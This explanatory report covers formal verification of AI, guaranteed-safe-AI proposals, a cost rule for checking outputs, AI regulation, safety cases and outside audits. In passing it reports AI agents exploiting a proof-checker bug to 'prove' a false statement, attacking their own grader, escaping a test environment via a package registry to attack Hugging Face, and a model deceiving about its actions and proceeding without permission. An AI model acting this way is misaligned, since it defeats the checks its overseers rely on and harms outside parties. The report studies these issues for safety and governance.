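Lean's kernel has failed the soundness condition. According to Lean's release notes, as Kang and Kim describe them, version 4.32.1 fixed a kernel bug that someone found with the help of an OpenAI model. Version 4.34.0 fixed three more soundness problems, which OpenAI reported after using AI to attack the checker. An OpenAI agent had used one of them to produce two "proofs" of a false statement. In Lean's logic every statement follows from a false one, so anyone who knew of the bug could have "proved" any theorem.

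Such a bug affects an earlier Lean proof only if the proof uses it. A mathematician is unlikely to do that by accident, but a model that tries thousands of proofs and keeps whatever passes might find a bug by chance or search for one. In the July attack on Hugging Face, the agents first attacked the program that graded their work. OpenAI built its October proofs on a version of Lean released after the fixes, but nobody has proved that the current kernel is free of such bugs. The practical safeguards are to keep the kernel small enough for people to inspect and to recheck important proofs with an independently written checker.

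The consistency of the theory is a much smaller worry. Gödel showed that no consistent theory with enough arithmetic can prove its own consistency, so we must always take this condition partly on trust. Safety proofs need only consistency from the theory. Suppose a theory proves that a program never causes some harm, but the program does cause it on one input after a million steps. A record of those steps would then be a proof that the harm occurs, so the theory would prove both a statement and its opposite, making it inconsistent. Every proof in the theory shares the assumption of consistency, which logicians have studied for about a century.

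The specification causes problems far more often, as in the empty-list example. A security rule can have the same flaw if its formal definition of "no escape" from a test environment omits a way out.

Even when the other three conditions hold, a proof may not guarantee a system's safety if the model it relies on differs from the real system. In the test environment that OpenAI's agents escaped from, a package registry supplied software to the agents. The developers had tested the environment as if the registry could only deliver packages, but the real one could also send requests to other servers. Kang and Kim point out that a safety proof based on that assumption would have been valid, and the agents would still have escaped. Pure mathematics does not have this problem, because objects such as the zeta function have no installed version that could differ from their definition.

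### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want proofs about the effects of AI systems on people and their surroundings as well as about code. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, give the name "guaranteed safe AI" to a family of such approaches. Their 17 authors include Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and the first, David Dalrymple, works at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. A guarantee of this kind has three components:

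- A *world model* describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its environment.
- A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable.
- A *verifier* produces a certificate that the system meets the specification, as long as the world model is right.

Suppose robots install solar panels on roofs. The world model would predict what each movement does to the panel, the roof and any animal nearby. Some predictions involve known probabilities, such as the chance of a strong gust. When nobody can quantify the uncertainty, as with what a frightened bird will do, the model should allow for every plausible case. The specification might limit the chance of serious damage to one in a million per roof. Dalrymple and colleagues say that society would ideally choose such limits through collective deliberation.

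The best certificate would be a proof that covers every input. If nobody can find one, the verifier might prove an upper limit on the probability of harm, or estimate that limit using a method that becomes more accurate with more computing. The certificate covers the whole system, including its hardware and ordinary software, so a developer can use a language model in it without understanding how the model works.

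This proposal includes a world model, unlike the checks described so far. A refund rule or a postcondition restricts what the system outputs. Showing that no person or animal gets hurt also requires a model of what those outputs cause.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that dangerous AI systems should meet standards at least as strict as those for aircraft and nuclear plants, and that testing alone cannot show that they do. OpenAI had evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. They also compare AI with bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and a deeper theory of engineering later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. The comparison supports the need for better theory, but less clearly the need for proof, since engineers also rely on safety margins, inspections and experience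 with earlier bridges.

### Can anyone write the specification?

Most of what people want from GPT-style systems has no formal specification. Nobody can state exactly what makes a condolence letter kind or a summary fair. Many harms also lack a formal specification. For example, no known formula distinguishes manipulation from a useful conversation that changes someone's mind.

Dalrymple and colleagues agree that harm and causation are hard to define formally, but they point to theoretical proposals for defining both and to narrower definitions for particular settings. They also suggest using several specifications at once, or a range of them learned from data, so that safety does not depend on a single wording. This would help if the specifications had different flaws, but not if they all left out the same harm.

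Supporters of the approach have conceded in public discussion that very capable general-purpose chatbots may not be safe to release until somebody solves the broader problem of giving AI systems human values. They argue that narrower systems can provide much of the economic benefit. The solar-panel robots, for example, could be limited to talking to people through a fixed script. This is a reasonable answer for robots, but it leaves out most of the ways people use language models today.

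A specification can also be too cautious. If it forbids every action that might conceivably cause harm, the verifier may be able to approve only a system that does nothing, such as a robot that never moves. Supporters regard this as the most likely way for the approach to fail, but they argue that some valuable tasks, such as installing solar panels, allow specifications that leave the system enough freedom to do the work. Showing this would require building, for each task, a system that both passes verification and does the work.

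### Can anyone model the world well enough?

The other main objection is that the guarantee fails wherever the world model doesn't match reality. If a roof is rotten under its tiles, a model that assumes sound timber will give a valid proof of a false conclusion. The problem is greater for systems that deal with people, because the model may have to predict human behavior.

Dalrymple and colleagues do not require the model to be exact, but it should cover every future effect that matters to the specification and, where possible, err on the side of caution. For example, if the model assumes that any roof might bear only half its rated load, the proof will still hold for a roof that bears three-quarters. Supporters add that engineers already prove properties of aircraft controllers without a perfect model of the air. A system could also compare the model's predictions with what happens and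 switch to a safe mode when the two differ.

These replies are strongest where the physics is well understood and stopping is safe. A robot that detects the roof sagging more than predicted can back away. But an aircraft cannot stop in mid-air, and some discrepancies appear only after the damage has happened. Allowing for more possibilities also makes the proof harder, perhaps so hard that no useful behaviour passes.

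Supporters expect that AI would have to write much of the world model, because a detailed one would be too large for people to write by hand. Such a model would need much closer scrutiny than an AI-written proof, which the kernel can check without reference to the world. No program can check a model of a roof that way, because someone has to measure real roofs, and the measurements will cover only some roofs in some conditions.

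## How strict the checks should be: stakes, cost and legal duty

A check can cost more than the errors it prevents, so whether to check a given kind of output depends on the check's cost and how much loss it prevents on average. Few people, for example, would pay for a machine-checked proof of a restaurant recommendation.

### A rule for one decision

Let *e* be the chance that an output is wrong, *c* the share of wrong outputs that the check catches, and *L* the loss when a wrong output takes effect. Let *k* be the cost of one check, *f* the share of right outputs that it rejects, and *V* the value lost each time that happens. The check is worth making when

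e × c × L > k + (1 − e) × f × V

Suppose 5% of outputs are wrong, and a $20 check catches 90% of the errors and never rejects a correct output. If an error costs $2,000, the check saves an average of 0.05 × 0.9 × $2,000 = $90 per output, well above its price. If an error costs $100, the check saves only $4.50 and is not worth making. The check breaks even when an error costs about $444. If it also rejects 5% of correct outputs, at a cost of $50 each, the break-even point rises to about $497.

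Small changes can reverse the decision. In each row below, an error costs $2,000.

| Situation | Average saving | Cost | Worth making? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | $90 | $20 | Yes |
| A second check of the same quality, after the first | about $9 | $20 | No |
| A better model, wrong 1% of the time | $18 | $20 | No |
| The better model with an automated check | $18 | $0.02 | Yes |

The second row assumes that the two checks miss errors independently, so the real saving would probably be smaller. The third row supports the view that better models need less checking. But that argument depends on what a check costs, and automated checks can be cheap. OpenAI estimates that monitoring its agents adds 20% to the computing needed to run them, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). At that rate, monitoring a task that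 costs $5 in computing adds about $1. That excludes the stricter security around the agents, which OpenAI says has caused significant costs and delays to its research.

### Where the rule fails

The rule requires an error rate, and often nobody has a good estimate of it. A company that has tried its system on 30 cases without a failure can conclude only that the failure rate is probably below 10%. With $2,000 at stake, the $20 check could save anything from nothing to $180 per output, so the company can't use the rule to decide until it runs more trials.

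A company may also count only its own losses. Suppose a wrong output costs the company $100 and its customer $1,900. The check saves $90 in total but only $4.50 for the company, which will skip it unless the law or the customer makes it pay for the rest. In the Flycatcher case, the lawyer skipped the check and his client lost the lawsuit. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that AI training may do some damage to outsiders, provided that the damage is bounded and the developer can afford to pay for it and actually does. He regards unbounded damage as very different.

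Irreversible harm is another difficulty for the rule. A bank can usually correct a wrong entry in an account, but nobody can undo a death. People who act without a check may lose the chance to stop, and the rule gives no value to keeping that choice open by waiting.

Finally, the rule treats each output separately, although thousands of copies of a model can make the same mistake. Suppose a bank has 1,000 branches that each use a model for one decision with $2,000 at stake. If each decision has an independent 5% chance of being wrong, the bank will make about 50 errors and lose roughly $100,000. If there is instead a 5% chance of a shared flaw that makes every decision wrong, the average loss is the same, but the bank loses either nothing or $2 million. A $2 million loss may ruin the bank even if it can absorb $100,000 every year.

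### Approval before release, or checks for each use

People who want strict control usually take medicines as their model. A manufacturer must show trial results to a regulator and may not sell the drug until the regulator approves it. Mowshowitz reports that Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, has asked a court for something similar, a halt to the development of ChatGPT until third parties have approved its guardrails. Uthmeier argues in his motion that OpenAI provides a service without fully knowing how it works, and that the company concedes the technology could threaten human survival. OpenAI replied that it was open to working with states on policies for the whole industry.

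David Robinson, who worked on safety transparency at OpenAI for more than three years before resigning, gives the better argument for acting early. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* summarises his essay in The Atlantic. Robinson objects to "iterative deployment", OpenAI's practice of releasing systems and fixing problems as they emerge, because he thinks it is bound to produce failures. Nuclear engineers and airlines learned to build in redundancy after disasters that killed thousands. He argues that AI developers use far less of it, although an irreversible loss of control over AI would do more harm than any single meltdown. He criticises the company's culture but does not propose a particular law.

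Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, thinks existing law is enough. He agrees that unsafe laboratories should be shut down, but points to the civil and criminal liability that companies already face for rogue agents. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* lists Huang, President Trump and the investor David Sacks among those who argue that the industry needs no new laws to make its technology safe. The advantage of liability over approval is that it makes a company take other people's losses into account without requiring a regulator to judge every product in advance. But it works only if the victim can trace the harm to the company and the company can pay, and it offers little protection against an irreversible disaster.

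Others want the user to decide how much checking each use needs. *Generative AI Models* (Alt, Ibisch and colleagues, 2025), from the German Federal Office for Information Security, advises companies and public authorities to analyse the risks of their own case before they adopt a model. It also warns that some risks come from the models themselves and that nobody can remove them entirely without making the models less useful. The office used a language model to help translate the document into English. It decided that confidentiality did not matter, since the text would be public, but that false statements did, so people proofread and verified the translation.

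Strict approval also harms people by delaying useful tools, though this harm is harder to see. Suppose a diagnostic tool would prevent 40 serious errors a month (an invented figure). A six-month review would then allow 240 errors that the tool would have prevented, so the review is justified only if it prevents more harm than that. The people who would otherwise do the work also make mistakes. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, the AI alone outscored clinicians who used conventional resources, so a regulator who insisted on an error-free model would have kept the higher-scoring option out of the clinic.

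But that comparison depends heavily on the use. When Bean and colleagues gave language models to members of the public, people identified fewer of the relevant conditions than a control group. A regulator who had to approve or reject "the model" would find that the two studies support opposite decisions. Medicines regulators avoid part of this problem by approving a drug for stated conditions, but a general-purpose model has far too many uses for anyone to run a trial of each.

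The two sides are often talking about different hazards. Whether a wrong answer does harm depends mainly on who uses it and for what, so it makes sense to base the checks on how the model is used. But a model that can break into other companies' computers has that ability whatever its customers use it for. Approval before release could have come too late to prevent the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI's agents carried it out during testing. For hazards of this kind, someone has to check the developer's safeguards before training or testing begins.

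Pre-release testing can reveal reasons not to release a model. Mowshowitz describes how OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after its own tests showed that the model was more deceptive about what it had done than its predecessor, and sometimes went ahead without permission. But OpenAI chose the tests and made the decision, and a company under more commercial pressure might have released the model. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of a company post, reports that OpenAI now wants several developers to adopt the same thresholds, because a developer that holds back alone can fall behind its competitors. The proposal does not specify the thresholds or how a developer would pass the checks.

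### What the rules require

The European Union's AI Act regulates both AI models and their uses. Since August 2025, companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU have had to document how they trained and tested them. Developers of the most powerful models, those with "systemic risk", must also run their own adversarial tests, reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company assesses these risks. It covers models OpenAI has released and, in some cases, models it uses internally, where the concern is that they might get around human oversight.

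For high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, the Act requires an appropriate level of accuracy and a design that lets people oversee the system and override it. The supplier must state the system's accuracy in the instructions, but the Act sets no minimum figure. In most of these uses the supplier also does the required assessment before sale, and national authorities can later impose fines of up to the same 3% or €15 million. These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, had postponed them to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already covers.

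The Act also requires that overseers be able to stay aware of automation bias. This is a weak safeguard if it only means warning them. Qazi and colleagues studied physicians who had been trained to evaluate AI output critically, and planted errors still lowered their scores.

Illinois has gone further than other American states by requiring independent audits. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, developers of the most advanced systems must publish their safety practices, report significant incidents and protect employees who raise concerns. From 1 January 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, those with more than $500 million in revenue the previous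 year must also hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company just above the revenue threshold, $3 million is about 0.6% of a year's revenue, so a bad audit report may matter more than the fine. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the delay gives developers time to combine this work with what California and New York already require.

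California regulates the auditors instead. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains two laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026. Under AB 1405, from 1 January 2029, anyone who sells or carries out audits of compliance with the state's AI laws must first register with a state agency. Auditors may not review their own earlier work or have a financial interest that would impair their judgement, and they must keep their reports for at least ten years. SB 813 adds a voluntary credential for organisations that want government recognition.

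Neither California law requires developers to get an audit, though an audit can reduce a developer's legal liability for harm. One of the sponsors, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said that "we cannot expect industry to simply grade its own homework", according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. Developers in California can still rely on their own assessments unless another law requires an outside audit. Newsom has already ordered officials to bring some of the deadlines forward by about a year, and is considering whether to place credentialed auditors inside AI companies.

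American regulators set out a system for checking banks' models in 2011, in guidance known as SR 11-7. *Model Risk Management for Generative AI In Financial Institutions* (Bhattacharyya, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes how staff at the bank Wells Fargo would apply it to language models. Each model gets a risk rating for its particular use, and that rating sets the minimum amount of checking. The rating depends on how far the business relies on the output, how much damage errors could do, how complex the model is, and whether the necessary controls are feasible.

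1. The developers test the model for accuracy, completeness and other qualities.
2. Separate validators review those tests and run their own, including tests for hallucination and for performance under unusual conditions.
3. The validators approve the model for use only if the controls and the monitoring plan are adequate.
4. Staff monitor the model in use, and the validators periodically review the monitoring.

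This regime is the closest of these to the cost rule, because its strictness depends on the stakes. A tool that summarises customers' complaints could get a lower rating than one that helps to write credit memos, even if both run on the same model. The guidance has no fine of its own. Within the bank, the immediate sanction is that validators withhold approval. Supervisors can also act against a bank whose risk management they consider unsound.

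These rules mostly require companies to test systems and keep records. None requires a person or program to check every answer a chatbot gives. A duty to check individual answers is more likely to come from a profession's own rules, such as lawyers' duty to read the cases they cite.

### Safety cases

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, trace the method to safety-critical industries. The £100 payment program described earlier can serve as a small example. The main claim is that the agent can't spend more than £100, and it rests on three others:

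- The program refuses any payment that would take the total above £100. The evidence is a proof.
- The agent has no other way to move money. The evidence is a list of its tools and passwords, and a report from people who tried to find another route.
- The installed program is the one in the proof. The evidence is a comparison of the two.

If an attacker finds another route to the money, the main claim fails even though the proof is still correct. A reviewer can use the structure to see where to look. For most AI systems, the evidence will be less certain than a proof. Anthropic thinks a mathematical guarantee of real-world safety is probably infeasible, and says a safety case should ideally give an upper limit on the probability of catastrophe.

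On 28 September 2026, OpenAI published guidelines for structured safety documentation in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. The company now believes that a developer should have to produce this documentation before it starts or continues reinforcement learning on a leading model. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because models gain new abilities as they improve, which makes the safety argument harder to complete than one for an aircraft or a nuclear plant.

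The documentation covers how the developer trains the model to behave, contains it during training, and monitors what it does. Bu Shuqing's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, gives the fullest account of the procedure. After the training team makes its case, a member of another team looks for flaws in the argument and writes a dissent with a separate estimate of the risk. The training team must answer the dissent. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the run.

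A training run stops automatically if nobody responds to a high-priority alert in time. If a discovery, such as a new security hole, could invalidate the safety case, OpenAI must start its procedure for pausing every affected run. Stopping by default is sensible because a false alarm wastes only some training time.

OpenAI's guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, and The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out that they do not cover the use of a finished model inside or outside the company. A safety case for training may show that agents are unlikely to escape, but it is no evidence that a chatbot will give a voter the right deadline. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) said that the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before public release.

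Mowshowitz thinks the guidelines would be a great improvement if OpenAI fully carried them out. But he worries that a list of known risks will omit new ones. He also wants a model's attempt to break the rules to count as an incident even when a safeguard stops it. *OpenAI has already ended an internal pause*, a post on the Alignment Forum, adds that developers should publish their safety criteria before they decide whether a model meets them, so that they can't adjust the criteria to fit the model.

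### What an outsider could verify

Bu reports that the guidelines give auditors enough access to test the safety case, require records of agents' activity that nobody can alter, and promise to publish the findings of serious investigations. If OpenAI keeps to them, this is roughly what different outsiders could establish:

| Promise | A member of the public | An auditor with access |
|---|---|---|
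| Another team wrote a dissent, and the trainers answered it | Cannot tell | Can read both |
| Training stopped after an unanswered alert | Cannot tell | Can compare the alerts with the training records |
| Published findings match what happened | Can read only the findings | Can compare them with the agents' records |

Public documents support only a limited judgement. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded developers' published safety policies and supported each score with quotations. The median developer scored 18%. A company that matched the highest score on each criterion would have scored only 54%. These grades measure what companies promise, so a company could score well and still ignore its policy.

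Voluntary disclosure is also weak because companies can choose what to report. OpenAI began publishing regular reports of its models' misbehaviour in September 2026, but The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain* notes that the company had acknowledged some earlier incidents only after third parties made them public. OpenAI's own head of alignment research, Kai Chen, says that decisions about AI need evidence that outsiders can examine.

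On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements giving more access to four outside organisations that study AI models: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz sets out the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Six people from Apollo will spend four months inside the company, with access to selected models, training data and monitoring records, to test whether models could work against their developers without being detected. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, a narrower task than it had proposed.

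OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential material from its reports, even if that material is evidence for a conclusion, but it cannot ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may tell readers how a removal affects what they can conclude. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had pledged in September to give evaluators the same access as an employee. Mowshowitz argues that these agreements fall well short, since the evaluators cannot read the company's internal messages and can talk only to certain staff. He also finds that none of the four is assigned to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. An auditor would need that assignment and access to the records to find out whether a training run stopped when nobody answered an alert.
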